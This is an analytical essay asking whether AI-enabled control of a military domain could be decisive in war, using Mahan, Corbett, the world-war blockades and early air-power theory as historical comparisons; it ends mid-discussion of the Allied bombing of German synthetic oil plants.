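# Would AI-enabled control of a military domain win a war?

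## What controlling a domain means, and what would count as decisive

A military domain is a setting where forces operate and that two sides can contest separately from the rest of a war. The five usually listed are land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. Since the end of the nineteenth century, strategists have argued in turn that mastery of the sea, the air, information and cyberspace would win wars, and since about 2014 there has been a similar argument about artificial intelligence (AI). If one state has AI that can enter almost any enemy computer network, or pick out almost every enemy vehicle from satellite and radar data, and the other state has nothing comparable, has the first state won?

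A state that controls a domain has an advantage, but entering a network does not disband an army, and a tank that someone has spotted can still fire. The state still has to use its advantage to defeat the enemy, and the enemy will respond. Military history has plenty of cases in which a state gained control of a domain but did not defeat its enemy.

### Domains, control and denial

The air domain has clearer boundaries than cyberspace. The U.S. Air Force's manual on fighting for control of the air, *Counterair Operations* (2019), defines the air domain as extending from the Earth's surface to the height where the atmosphere no longer matters to operations. The service's collection of doctrine summaries, *Air Force Doctrine Smart Book* (2026), describes cyberspace as a global domain of linked networks and the data in them, with three layers: physical equipment, software and data, and the accounts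 and identities of users. A state can be strong in one layer and absent from another. For example, an intruder may read every message on a network without possessing any of its machines.

Sensing means detecting and tracking forces by radar, camera, satellite or intercepted signal. It is not on the official list of domains, but it is similar enough to belong with them, because each side tries to sense while preventing the other from doing so.

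Controlling a domain (older writers say "commanding" it) means being able to use it for one's own purposes while largely preventing the enemy from doing so. Denying a domain means only keeping the enemy from using it safely, which a side can do even if it can't control the domain. For example, missile batteries on a coast can make a strait too dangerous for an enemy fleet even if their owner has no fleet to send through it.

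Exploitation is what a side does with control, such as blockading ports, bombing, landing troops, disabling computer systems or guiding weapons. Military writers have long distinguished exploitation from control itself. In *Some Principles of Maritime Strategy*, Corbett (1911) valued command of the sea for the lines of communication it secured, according to HistoryNet, a military history site. Francis (2020), in *A House Built on Sand*, a history of American air doctrine, quotes a 1955 Air Force manual on the need to "gain and exploit" a dominant position.

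### Degrees of control

American doctrine ranks control of the air in three degrees: parity, superiority and supremacy. *The Evolution of Airpower*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, puts air denial below parity. The Royal Australian Air Force has a similar category, the "unfavourable air situation".

| Condition | What it means for the side concerned |
|---|---|
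| Air denial | The enemy can prevent it from operating in the air |
| Air parity | Neither side has control, and both may meet significant interference |
| Air superiority | It can conduct operations at a given time and place without prohibitive interference from aircraft or missiles |
| Air supremacy | The enemy cannot interfere effectively within the area of operations |

Air superiority rules out "prohibitive" interference, so the enemy may still shoot down aircraft, but not enough to stop the operation. Air supremacy also rules out "effective" interference, so the enemy's attempts have little or no effect.

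One war can pass through several of these conditions in a few weeks. The U.S. Air Force gives the example of the 1973 Arab-Israeli War. Egyptian surface-to-air missiles in the Sinai kept the Israeli Air Force from carrying out its missions, while Egypt's own air force could not interfere with Israeli movements on the ground. Maneuver in the air and on the ground more or less stopped for 48 hours. Israel broke the deadlock by sending infantry against the missile batteries. This allowed its aircraft to regain superiority along the whole front and, by the end of the war, to achieve supremacy.

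Both superiority and supremacy can be limited to a particular area or altitude. A side may control the air at high altitude but not near the ground. The aircraft, radars and missiles that produce control have limited range, and aircraft have to land. The enemy also repairs its losses, moves its batteries and tries new tactics. Francis found that American doctrine included such limits early on. Army regulations of 1935 described complete control of the air as "unlikely ever to be accomplished", a 1940 manual called it "seldom practicable", and the 1943 edition added the idea of local air superiority. The Air Force's current view is that superiority over an enemy of similar strength may not be possible in all places or at all times.

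Similar limits apply in cyberspace and sensing. A cyber attacker needs access, meaning a working presence inside an enemy's computer system, before it can affect that system. Access to a railway's scheduling software doesn't help against an air-defense radar, and it ends when the defender finds the intruder or fixes the vulnerability. In sensing, clouds can block an optical satellite's view of objects that radar would still detect.

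### Where AI comes in

AI can help a military control a domain in four main ways. First, it can find targets. Battlefield sensors already produce more data than people can assess in time to act on it, according to CSIS, and software can sort that data much faster. Second, AI can find flaws in an enemy's software and use them to gain access, though defenders can also use it to find and repair flaws in their own. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes both uses. Third, AI can help staffs to plan and commanders to decide faster. Fourth, it can guide uncrewed weapons when jamming has cut the link to a human operator.

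These uses help more at some stages of an attack than at others. For targets that turn up at short notice, the U.S. Air Force breaks the work into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. AI could speed up all six, but "engage" also requires a weapon within range and enough weapons for the number of targets. If a state can see ten thousand vehicles but has only a thousand missiles, better sensing does not solve the shortage.

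### From control to an enemy's defeat

According to an older edition of the U.S. Air Force's counterair doctrine, the United States had held at least air superiority in every conflict since the Korean War. One of those conflicts was Vietnam. By Francis's figures, enemy action destroyed 2,561 American airplanes and 3,587 helicopters there, and the United States lost the war. Air superiority let American aircraft operate but did not determine what their operations would achieve.

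In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling described two basic ways to get what one wants from an enemy. One can take it by brute force, or use coercion, threatening something worse unless the enemy hands it over. American troops took Mexico City by force in 1847, and the United States then traded the city for everything it wanted from the war. It hardly needed to state the threat, because the Mexican government had recently seen the bombardment of Vera Cruz.

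Schelling observed that brute force can accomplish only what requires no collaboration from the other side. A state that uses AI to control cyberspace or sensing does not thereby occupy territory. It can disable systems or direct weapons at enemy forces, but it must either coerce the enemy or send an army to obtain a surrender, a new border or a change of government.

Coercion itself can work by punishment or by denial. Punishment means hurting the enemy's people or economy until its leaders yield. Germany tried this with the V-2 rocket, a weapon meant to hurt Britain itself more than Allied forces, and the rocket carried too little explosive for the purpose. Denial means showing the enemy that its military strategy cannot succeed. American bombing in 1972 had some success of this kind, as Pape, in *Hammer and Anvil*, reads the episode, because together with South Vietnamese troops it stopped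 a conventional invasion by the North. (Coercion by denial is aimed at the enemy's whole plan for the war. Domain denial only makes one sea, sky or network unsafe to use.)

Military means can also be kinetic, working by physical destruction as bombs and missiles do, or non-kinetic, working through information, software or the electromagnetic spectrum. Russian jamming of satellite navigation over Ukraine, for instance, makes weapons that depend on it less accurate without anyone having to hit them. The Air Force's doctrine allows for lethal effects from both kinds of means. The more important difference for ending a war may be how long the damage lasts, since a jammed receiver works again when the jamming stops but a bombed one has to be replaced.

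### Three meanings of "decisive"

The word "decisive" causes trouble in this debate because it is vague. The U.S. Air Force's summary of its AI doctrine urges airmen to master the technology to gain "a decisive edge", which could mean many things.

In the narrowest sense, something is decisive if it wins a battle. The Israeli infantry attacks on the missile batteries in 1973 were decisive in this sense. In a stronger sense, something is decisive if it gives a country war-ending power, which is the ability to end a particular war on its own terms. Capturing Mexico City gave the United States this power over Mexico, but no leverage over Britain or France.

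The strongest sense of "decisive" covers every rival at once. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable" its holder "to achieve complete world domination". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, quote this definition and apply it to states and companies, but doubt that the winner of an AI race would gain such an advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds a time condition, requiring that the holder be able to secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely.

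*Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, makes two useful qualifications. The first is that the advantage is relative to current rivals, so a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. The second is that domination may require much more than the power to destroy. This fits Schelling's description of the Cold War, in which everyone took for granted that the United States could destroy a large part of Russia, but conquering Russia and using its economy was virtually out of the question.

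War-ending power is the right test for most of strategists' claims about the sea, the air, information and cyberspace, since those claims usually concerned a war against a particular enemy. The boldest claims about AI need the harder test of "decisive strategic advantage", which here means a lead great enough to impose one's terms on every rival, including nuclear powers. This definition is slightly weaker than Bostrom's, because a state might dictate terms to others without ruling them.

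### The chain a claim must complete

In strategy, a "theory of victory" explains how an advantage would lead to the desired political result despite what the enemy does. For AI-enabled control of a military domain, that explanation has six links.

1. A lead in AI gives control of the domain. Better software has to become actual access to enemy systems, or actual tracks of enemy forces.
2. The control lasts. It has to survive the enemy's repairs, concealment and changes of tactics for as long as the plan needs.
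3. The state can exploit it, with weapons, troops or prepared software ready while the control holds.
4. Exploitation defeats the enemy's strategy or its will to fight.
5. The enemy cannot answer with nuclear weapons or in another domain.
6. The result holds. The loser does not rearm, catch up or take up the fight again by other means.

Nuclear weapons make the fifth link especially demanding. Through most of history, a side had to beat the opposing army before it could devastate the country behind it. Schelling wrote that nuclear weapons allow "monstrous violence to the enemy without first achieving victory". A state losing in every domain can therefore still devastate its enemy if it has a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that can survive a first attack and be used to retaliate. Some analysts fear that AI could find the submarines and mobile launchers these forces depend on.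 Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to thwart the search.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes what it calls the dominance doctrine, the belief that an AI lead would complete the whole chain. On this view, the first state to automate AI research pulls too far ahead for anyone to catch up. It then develops new weapons, possibly including cyberweapons that disable a rival's means of retaliation, neutralizes its opponents with little loss to itself, and maintains an order that nobody can challenge. The account is least developed at the fourth link, where the leading state shuts down its rivals' AI programs "either through threat or actual military engagement". These are Schelling's coercion and brute force, which require different capabilities and fail for different reasons.

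A decisive strategic advantage requires all six links in the chain to hold against every rival. For war-ending power against a state without nuclear weapons, the fifth link can be weaker, and the sixth needs to hold only for that enemy.

The number of links also affects the odds. If each of the six links had an independent four in five chance of holding, all six would hold only about a quarter of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). The figures are illustrative, and independence is the assumption most open to dispute. Battleships could win command of the sea but couldn't help troops in a trench two hundred miles inland. A general lead in AI, by contrast, might help at several links at once, by opening networks, locating submarines and speeding up weapons production. The more the links depend on that lead, the closer the chance of completing the chain comes to the chance that its weakest link holds.

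## Command of the sea and the blockades of the two world wars, 1890 to 1945

The modern argument that one domain can decide a war began with the sea. In 1890 Alfred Thayer Mahan, an American naval officer who taught at the Naval War College, published *The Influence of Sea Power upon History*, a study of European wars from 1660 to 1783. The book was partly a campaign for an American battleship fleet, as Classics of Strategy's *Alfred Thayer Mahan* points out. Foreign navies took it at least as seriously as his own did. The German emperor had copies placed on every ship in his fleet, and as far as Mahan knew, more of his books were translated into Japanese than into any other language.

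### Mahan: from trade to strangling the enemy

*Mahan on Naval Warfare* (1918), a selection from Mahan's books, argues that overseas trade makes a country rich, because goods travel more cheaply by water than by land, and that this wealth pays for wars. Trade needs merchant ships, and the ships need colonies or bases where they can load and shelter. They also need a navy to protect them, which the trade helps to pay for.

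Mahan argued that a navy should keep its battleships together, find the enemy's main fleet and beat it. Ships scattered along a coast, or sent out singly to hunt merchant vessels, would fall to a concentrated fleet. The winner would then have what he called "overbearing power on the sea", and could close the routes to the enemy's ports. The enemy would lose its export earnings, its customs revenue and finally its credit, and could no longer pay for the war.

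Mahan thought little of commerce raiding, the capture of merchant ships by individual cruisers. He compared a blockade to holding the gates of a city, and raiding to scouring the countryside for people on their way in. His best evidence was the American Civil War, in which he had served on blockade duty. The Union navy closed the Southern ports, which made the South's cotton almost useless for raising money. Confederate raiders such as the *Alabama* drove the Union's merchant ships off the oceans, but neutral ships kept carrying the Union's trade because the South could not close Northern ports.

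The Union also had armies, and they invaded the South. In a later book on the War of 1812, Mahan estimated that without the blockade a Union victory, if it came at all, would have taken three lives for every two actually lost. He credited the navy with a large effect, but he saw the blockade as helping the armies win.

### Corbett: control of communications

Corbett, a British historian who lectured to naval officers, gave a more cautious account in 1911. He argued that nobody can own the open sea or keep an army on it, and that apart from fishing, its only value is for transport. He therefore defined command of the sea as control of maritime communications, the routes that merchant ships, troopships and supplies have to use.

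He also attacked the common assumption that when one side loses command, the other gains it. In most naval wars neither side has it. Even a clear winner's control is incomplete. After Britain destroyed French naval power at Quiberon Bay in 1759, the French still captured a British transport between Cork and Portsmouth. When Corbett called control permanent and general, he meant only that the enemy could not interfere seriously enough to affect the outcome of the war.

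Corbett divided naval operations into three kinds:

- Securing command means beating the enemy's fleet in battle or shutting it in port.
- Disputing command is the task of the weaker side, which tries to stop the stronger one from using the sea freely.
- Exercising command means using the routes, by stopping enemy trade, protecting one's own, carrying armies overseas or blocking an invasion.

A navy has to divide its ships among these tasks. Battleships secure command, but they are too expensive and too few to patrol trade routes, so cruisers do that. The battle fleet also needs cruisers to find the enemy. Nelson left so many of his cruisers on the Mediterranean routes that an enemy fleet once got past him. The English made the opposite mistake in their second war against the Dutch, in the 1660s, when they concentrated on fleet battles. They made little provision for using the command they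 thought they had won, and left the Dutch free to attack the naval base at Chatham.

A stronger fleet may be unable to bring a weaker one to battle. An army can usually march on another army, but a fleet can retire into a defended port, and then only troops can force it out. A navy can, however, start stopping merchant ships without waiting for a battle. Corbett noted that economic pressure at sea can begin on the first day of a war, whereas on land it normally follows a victory.

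The best-known way to dispute command is to keep a "fleet in being". The phrase comes from 1690, when the English admiral Lord Torrington had about 56 English and Dutch ships of the line against some 70 French ones. He proposed staying close to the French, avoiding battle and waiting for reinforcements. While he watched them, the French could not attack the coast or merchant shipping without serious risk. The government misunderstood the plan and ordered him to fight. He lost the Battle of Beachy Head but broke off early enough to save most of his fleet, and no invasion followed.

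Mahan and Corbett disagreed about why England escaped. Corbett gave much of the credit to Torrington's method. Mahan thought a beaten and crippled fleet had deterred nobody, and that England was saved by a slow French pursuit or by troop transports that were not ready. The episode can't settle the question, because the French both faced a damaged but surviving fleet and had an admiral who was slow to chase it. Even Corbett held that a fleet in being can deny the enemy something but cannot win anything that requires command. The French tried to use such a fleet offensively in 1691, cruising for fifty days to catch a great English convoy while avoiding the English fleet. They missed the convoy and captured a few ships from another.

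Corbett's most important disagreement with the strong version of sea power was about how wars end. He wrote that naval pressure alone works by exhaustion. It is slow, and it annoys neutrals and a country's own merchants so much that governments are tempted to accept an inconclusive peace. He argued that because people live on land, great wars are nearly always settled by what an army can do there, or by fear of what the fleet will allow an army to do.

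### Britain's blockade of Germany, 1914 to 1919

Britain entered the First World War with a larger fleet than Germany's and a favorable position, since every German route to the Atlantic ran either through the English Channel or between Scotland and Norway. Mines, torpedo boats and submarines made it too dangerous to wait outside German harbors as Nelson's captains had waited outside French ones, so the Royal Navy blocked the two exits from a distance. It did this without winning a decisive battle like Trafalgar. Britain lost more ships than Germany at Jutland in 1916, the one major battle between the two fleets, but the blockade continued unchanged.

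German ships were easier to stop than Germany's overseas trade, which continued through neutral countries, as Kramer (2020) explains in *Naval Blockade (of Germany)*. A cargo of American cotton or lard could land in Rotterdam or Copenhagen and continue by rail. British merchants also kept up some trade with Germany, which had been one of their main trading partners, and the student-journal article *The British Blockade During World War I* describes how hard Parliament found it to stop them.

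Britain tightened the system in stages. In March 1915 it announced that it would stop all goods going to or from Germany. It made neutral importers guarantee that they would not sell to Germany, limited neutral countries' imports to roughly their peacetime needs, and refused coal to ships whose owners did not cooperate. The United States repeatedly protested this treatment of neutral trade. Mahan had predicted in general terms that a dominant navy would stretch the legal definition of a blockade and that neutral countries would decide whether it could. In 1917 the United States, the most powerful neutral, joined the war on Britain's side and began restricting its exports to Germany's neighbors.

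By 1918 German imports had fallen to a fifth of their prewar volume, according to Kramer. Industry coped better than households. German chemists made nitrates from the air to replace those from Chile, factories found substitutes for cotton and copper, and Germany produced more guns and explosives in 1917 than in 1915. But before the war Germany had also imported about a quarter of its food and much of its animal feed and fertilizer. In the winter of 1916–17, after a poor potato harvest, many city dwellers lived largely on turnips, and by the following summer the official ration had fallen to around 1,000 calories a day.

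The blockade's death toll is uncertain. German health officials claimed in December 1918 that it had killed 763,000 civilians, and a later study put the number at 424,000. According to the encyclopedia article *Blockade of Germany (1914–1919)*, Kramer warned that many authors have repeated an estimate of this kind without noticing its partisan source. Evidence about children is firmer. Cox (2014) used the heights and weights of nearly 600,000 German schoolchildren and found severe malnutrition, though the British had often dismissed German complaints of hunger as propaganda. Working-class children suffered most. The children recovered quickly after the war, helped by food from Germany's former enemies.

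It is harder to say how much of the hunger and the fall in imports the blockade caused. Russia, Britain and France had been major suppliers or customers of Germany, and war would have ended most of that trade even without a blockade. The army took farm workers and horses, and explosives factories took nitrates that would otherwise have gone into fertilizer. Badly designed price controls encouraged farmers to feed potatoes to pigs or sell on the black market. The blockade made all these problems worse because Germany could not import enough to make up for them.

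Historians also disagree about how much the blockade contributed to Germany's defeat. *The British Blockade During World War I* maintains that it "truly broke Germany's back". Avner Offer, in *The First World War: An Agrarian Interpretation* (1989), treats food as central, observing that Germany ran short of food but never of rifles or shells. Osborne (2014), in *Naval Warfare*, says only that the blockade contributed.

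The order of events favors the weaker claim. Germany got through its worst winter in 1916–17 and fought for almost two more years, during which it forced Russia out of the war and came close to breaking the Allied line in France. It asked for an armistice only after its 1918 offensives had failed and Allied armies were driving it back. Hunger had weakened those offensives, and some German units stopped to loot captured food stores. But if the offensives had succeeded, it would have been much harder to force Germany to give in by blockade.

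The German battle fleet spent most of the First World War as a fleet in being. It tied down the larger British fleet and, in the Baltic, protected shipments of Swedish iron ore. Corbett had warned that staying on the defensive too long demoralizes a navy, and in October 1918 German sailors mutinied when their admirals ordered a last attack. The blockade continued for eight months after the armistice, though the Allies allowed some food through from March 1919, and it let them press Germany to sign the peace treaty.

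### Submarines against Britain

Germany never controlled the Atlantic in either world war, but it tried to deny Britain the use of it. Submarines were well suited to this because they could slip past a stronger surface fleet.

In December 1916 Henning von Holtzendorff, the head of the German naval staff, calculated that Britain would have to ask for peace within five months if submarines sank 600,000 tons of shipping a month without warning. Germany began the campaign in February 1917, and in April the Allies and neutrals lost about 880,000 tons of shipping, nearly all of it to submarines. The monthly target was achievable, but Britain did not surrender. Holtzendorff had wrongly assumed that the British would go on behaving much as they had before.

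The British rationed food, plowed up pasture and, from May 1917, introduced convoys, groups of merchant ships sailing together under escort. Naval officers had resisted them, partly because a convoy looked like a large target. But the ocean is so big that thirty ships together are not much easier to find than one. Most submarines therefore met nothing, and one that found a convoy could attack only a few ships before the escorts came after it. Losses among convoyed ships ran below one percent. By September 1918, monthly losses from all causes were under 200,000 tons. The German submarine campaign had also brought the United States into the war, and about two million American soldiers crossed the Atlantic to France.

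Germany tried again in 1939 with better submarines, which hunted convoys in groups. They sank more than six million tons of shipping in 1942 and about 14 million over the whole war. But in May 1943 the Allies destroyed 41 submarines, and Admiral Karl Dönitz withdrew the rest from the main North Atlantic routes. Long-range aircraft, better radar and more escorts had closed the gaps where submarines had been safest, and Allied codebreakers helped convoys avoid them. Meanwhile, American shipyards were building merchant ships faster than the Germans could sink them.

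Neither German submarine campaign starved Britain or reopened the Atlantic to German trade, but both took up substantial Allied resources. Turner (1974) observes in *Missions of the U.S. Navy* that in the first war the Allies had to use large numbers of ships and aircraft to hunt a much smaller number of submarines.

For Mahan, controlling the sea meant using a superior battle fleet to keep it open to oneself and closed to the enemy. Stansfield Turner, an American vice admiral, concluded from this history that submarines and aircraft had made that combination unrealistic by 1945. A navy could hardly keep every enemy submarine out of the ocean, and enemy aircraft could make some waters too dangerous to enter. Turner therefore treated asserting one's own use of some seas at some times and denying some seas to the enemy at some times as separate aims, between which a navy has to divide its effort.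 To reinforce Europe across the Atlantic, the United States would put most of its effort into asserting its own use, while off Vietnam, where nobody challenged American ships, it worked to stop the enemy from bringing in supplies by sea.

Turner also pointed out that a navy can assert its use of the sea without sinking anything, by routing its ships around the enemy or misleading it about where they are, as long as the ships arrive.

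### The blockade of Japan

Japan is the strongest case for sea power. It is an island country with little oil or iron ore, and by 1941 it relied on rice from Korea and Taiwan. It went to war largely to secure the oil of the Dutch East Indies, which tankers had to carry some 3,000 miles home.

American submarines attacked this traffic from the first day of the war, at first with torpedoes that often failed. Their results improved greatly from 1943. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, an official postwar study, Japan began the war with about 6 million tons of merchant shipping and added 4.1 million by building, capture and requisition. Allied attacks and some accidents at sea sank or crippled 8.9 million tons, leaving about 1.2 million. Submarines accounted for 55 percent of the losses, and aircraft and mines for most of the rest.

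American submarines were much the same weapon as Germany's, but Japan was a far easier target than Britain. The Japanese navy had prepared for a decisive battle of the kind Mahan recommended and neglected the protection of merchant ships. It did not organize convoys on a large scale until late 1943. Japan's shipyards could not replace the losses, and neither could its allies. Besides its submarines, the United States had a fleet that broke Japanese naval power in the battles of the Philippine Sea and Leyte Gulf in 1944, and an army that retook the Philippines, which lie beside the route from the East Indies.

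Japan's oil imports had stopped by April 1945. By that summer the average Japanese diet had fallen to about 1,680 calories a day, and mines dropped by American bombers were closing the harbors that still received food and coal from the mainland. The Survey concluded that Japan would certainly have surrendered before the end of 1945, and probably before November, even without the atomic bombs, the Soviet entry into the war or an invasion. The historian Robert Newman later argued that the Survey's interviews with Japanese officials gave little support for such a confident estimate.

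No one can isolate the blockade's effect on Japan's surrender in August, because Japan had suffered too many other blows by then. American bombers had burned most of its large cities. The Americans had taken Okinawa and were preparing to land on Kyushu in November. Between August 6 and 9, the United States dropped two atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union declared war and invaded Manchuria, ending Japanese hopes that Moscow would help negotiate a peace.

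Japan still had more than five million men under arms, but it could no longer bring enough of them home or supply them properly. Japan's leaders had planned to make an invasion so bloody that the Americans would offer better terms. The blockade damaged that plan by depriving the defenders of fuel and food, so it was partly coercion by denial as well as punishment of civilians. But it threatened the plan only because the United States had an army ready to invade.

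### Counting the blockades

In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), the political scientist John Mearsheimer identified eight cases since the Napoleonic Wars in which one great power tried to coerce another with a blockade. He added the Union blockade of the Confederacy as a possible ninth, although neither side was strictly a great power. For each case, he asked whether the blockade alone had forced the enemy to surrender and whether it had contributed much to victory by armies on land.

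| War | Blockader | Target | Result for the blockader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Napoleonic Wars | France | Britain | Lost |
| Napoleonic Wars | Britain | France | Won, after armies defeated France |
| American Civil War | Union | Confederacy | Won, after armies defeated the South |
| Franco-Prussian War | France | Prussia | Lost |
| First World War | Germany | Britain | Lost |
| First World War | Britain and the United States | Germany and Austria-Hungary | Won, after defeating their armies |
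| Second World War | Germany | Britain | Lost |
| Second World War | Britain and the United States | Germany and Italy | Won, after defeating their armies |
| Second World War | United States | Japan | Won by coercion, with the blockade one cause among several |

The blockader won five times and lost four. In four of the five victories it had to defeat the enemy's army, and Mearsheimer judged that land power mattered at least as much as sea power in the fifth, against Japan. He concluded that blockades cannot coerce a great power on their own and rarely do much to weaken its army. Modern states can ration, stockpile and find substitutes, civilians can endure great suffering, and leaders who expect to lose power if defeated have reason to keep fighting.

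The count is good evidence against the claim that a blockade alone ends great-power wars. It is weaker evidence about how useful blockades are, because every state that could blockade a serious enemy also fought it by other means, often with allies. It therefore makes little sense to ask what the blockade achieved by itself. A blockade that deprives the enemy of a tenth of its steel, or forces it to keep men on farms, may shorten a war even if historians cannot credit the surrender to the navy.

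The table also omits the other half of exercising command, moving one's own forces. The Allied armies could not have landed in Normandy in 1944 if Germany had controlled the Channel. Mearsheimer's result and Corbett's theory are therefore more consistent than they first appear. Corbett expected fleets to decide wars mainly through what they allowed armies to do, and four of the five victories were decided that way.

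### When command of the sea paid

The effect of a blockade depended most on how much the enemy relied on imports. Japan had to bring in nearly all its oil by sea. Germany in 1914 had neutral neighbors, access to the Baltic and a large farming sector, so the blockade worked more slowly. Germany was even less exposed in the Second World War, at least at first, because the Soviet Union sold it oil and grain until Germany attacked in June 1941. For years afterward, Germany could still plunder occupied Europe.

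A blockade also takes time to work. Turner calls it a weapon of attrition and notes that people have usually found ways around one. The armistice came four years and three months after the blockade of Germany began, and Japan surrendered more than three and a half years after Pearl Harbor. Meanwhile, the blockader has to keep its own supplies moving, keep neutrals from opening new routes and avoid losing the war somewhere else.

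Britain needed allies with armies to avoid defeat on land. France and Russia did most of the fighting there while Britain was still building a mass army. When Russia collapsed, Germany gained access to Ukrainian grain by rail, which no navy could intercept, although deliveries in 1918 were far smaller than Berlin had hoped. If the French army had collapsed as well, Britain would have had no way to drive Germany out of France, even with every warship still on patrol.

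## Command of the air from Douhet to Kosovo, 1921 to 1999

The blockades of the two world wars took years to work, and the blockader usually needed an army to finish the war. Early advocates of air power thought bombers would avoid both problems, because they could fly over an enemy's army and attack the cities behind it on the first day. The best-known version of this argument came from Giulio Douhet, an Italian army officer who, according to Classics of Strategy, never learned to fly. He had watched Italy's armies fail for years to break through Austrian defenses in the First World War, and he concluded that modern firearms had made attacks on land too slow and deadly.

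### Douhet's argument

Douhet (1921), in *The Command of the Air*, started from the claim that nobody on the ground can stop an aircraft. He thought that antiaircraft guns hit their targets only by luck and that defending fighters could not know where an attack would come. If an enemy could reach twenty targets, the defender would need a force as strong as the whole attacking force at each one, or twenty times as many aircraft in total.

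A country could therefore protect itself only by destroying the enemy's air force. Douhet thought hunting for aircraft in flight was mostly a waste of time. He compared it to shooting birds while leaving their nests and eggs alone, and proposed bombing airfields, depots and aircraft factories instead. The side that did so first would gain command of the air, meaning it could fly and the enemy could not.

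He then calculated what bombers could destroy with command of the air. He assumed that 100 kilograms of explosives, incendiaries or poison gas would destroy everything within 25 meters. A circle 500 meters across has a hundred times that area, so destroying it would take 10 tons of these materials, or 20 tons of bombs including the casings. Ten aircraft could carry that much. A force of 1,000 bombers could destroy 50 such areas a day with half its aircraft flying.

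Douhet's evidence was thin. Austrian aircraft had dropped about 75 tons of bombs on the Italian town of Treviso in 32 raids over two and a half years, and the town survived. He argued that the same tonnage dropped in a single day would have destroyed it, because nobody would have had time to put out the fires.

Douhet expected the effect of bombing on morale to matter even more than the damage. People would flee the cities, public services would stop, and the population would force its government to make peace before the army and navy had mobilized. He wanted Italy to shrink its army and navy gradually and build up its air force until it could win command of the air.

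Douhet hardly distinguished between gaining command of the air and winning the war, and called it an axiom that conquering the command of the air "means victory". But he also called choosing targets the most difficult and delicate task in air warfare, and said that nobody could lay down rules for it. This leaves a large gap in his theory, because commanders whose bombers can hit anything still need a reason to think that hitting a particular target will make a government give in.

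He also considered a war between two countries with strong air forces, in which there might be no time for either to win command. Each should then bomb the other's territory and ignore its aircraft, accepting whatever damage it suffered in return. In this case Douhet relied entirely on punishment, expecting the side that dropped the most bombs in the shortest time to win.

### British and American versions

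Hugh Trenchard, who headed the Royal Air Force (RAF) through the 1920s, shared Douhet's faith in bombing's effect on morale. After the First World War he put the moral effect of bombing at twenty times the material effect, though he had no good measurements to support the ratio. He preferred to attack factories, docks and railways, expecting frightened workers to stay away. He thought bombers could attack without first defeating the enemy's air force, because heavy bombing would force the enemy to keep its aircraft at home for defense.

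Instructors at the U.S. Air Corps Tactical School in the 1930s developed a different version, the "industrial web" theory. They saw a modern economy as a web of interdependent industries, most of which bombers could stop by destroying a few well-chosen plants. One of their examples was a flood in Pittsburgh that closed a factory making a special propeller spring and held up aircraft production across the country. The theory required accurate bombing, which meant flying by day. The instructors expected well-armed bombers in tight formation to get through without fighter escorts.

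Kreuzer (2024) writes in *Beyond Air Superiority* that American doctrine still owes more to the Tactical School than to Douhet. He points out that both schools of thought made sense before radar. Defenders then had almost no warning of an attack, which is why the British politician Stanley Baldwin could tell Parliament in 1932 that the bomber would always get through.

### How the Allies won control over Germany

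By 1940 Britain had a chain of radar stations, which it used to direct its fighters towards incoming German bombers. The fighters no longer had to guard every target at once, and the German air force lost the Battle of Britain. It then bombed British cities at night for eight months and killed more than 40,000 civilians, but Britain did not make peace.

British and American bombers had similar trouble over Germany. The RAF tried daylight raids in 1940 but gave them up because of heavy losses. At night its crews often could not find a particular factory, so it turned to attacking whole cities. The fullest early record of the Allied bombing campaign is the report of the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), whose staff followed the Allied armies into Germany, collected factory records and questioned surviving leaders.

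The Americans kept bombing by day and targeted particular industries. About half of Germany's ball bearings came from plants around the town of Schweinfurt, which made it a nearly ideal target under the industrial web theory. In August 1943, 200 bombers attacked the town and 36 were lost, but output there in September fell to 35 percent of its earlier level. In a second raid in October, the Americans lost 62 of 228 bombers, more than a quarter. They could not sustain such losses and did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months. Meanwhile, Germany dispersed the industry, used up its stocks and redesigned equipment to need fewer ball bearings. The Survey found no evidence that the raids had measurably affected essential war production.

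In late February 1944, American bombers made a concentrated attack on German aircraft factories. This "nests and eggs" approach failed by itself. Buildings collapsed, but most of the machine tools inside still worked. The German air force accepted 39,807 new aircraft in 1944, compared with 15,596 in 1942, before the plants were attacked.

The Allies still won air superiority that spring, mainly by shooting down German fighters. Long-range escorts, above all the P-51 Mustang, could now accompany bombers deep into Germany, and their pilots had orders to seek out German fighters instead of staying close to the bombers. American forces claimed to have destroyed more than 1,100 German fighters in each of the first three months of 1944. The aircraft were much easier for Germany to replace than the experienced pilots. When the Allies landed in Normandy in June, the German air force had only 80 operational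 aircraft in France to oppose them, according to its own generals.

Douhet was wrong about how one side would gain command of the air. Bombing helped, because German fighters had to come up to defend the factories, but the Allies won command in the air battles that he had told air forces to avoid.

### What the bombing did to Germany

Air superiority came late in the war. Before then, bombing did great damage but did not stop German arms production from growing. Production tripled under Albert Speer, who became armaments minister in early 1942. The Survey studied ten bombed cities and found that production usually recovered within a few weeks of a raid. Most factories stood on the outskirts, away from the burned centers.

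The Survey argued that Germany had planned for a short war and had unused machines, workers and stocks to draw on. Later historians dispute this. Adam Tooze argues in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006) that Germany had mobilized heavily from the start, and that British raids on the Ruhr in 1943 stopped arms production from growing for several months. If he is right, output would have risen even faster without the raids, so total output is a poor measure of what bombing achieved.

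German morale suffered, but not in the way Douhet had expected. In July and August 1943 British raids destroyed about a third of the housing in Hamburg and killed tens of thousands of people. Speer told Hitler that more attacks like it might bring the war to a rapid end. The RAF later destroyed most other large German cities, but none of those raids caused the same shock. The Survey's interviews suggested that Germans lost faith in victory and in their leaders, and would have voted to end the war long before it ended if they had been given a vote. In 1944 the police arrested about one in every thousand Germans for political offenses, while most people kept going to work.

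The attacks that hurt Germany most came after the Allies had won air superiority. In May 1944 American bombers began a sustained campaign against the plants that made synthetic oil from coal.

| | Before the attacks | September 1944 |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the synthetic oil plants, tons a month | 316,000 | 17,000 |
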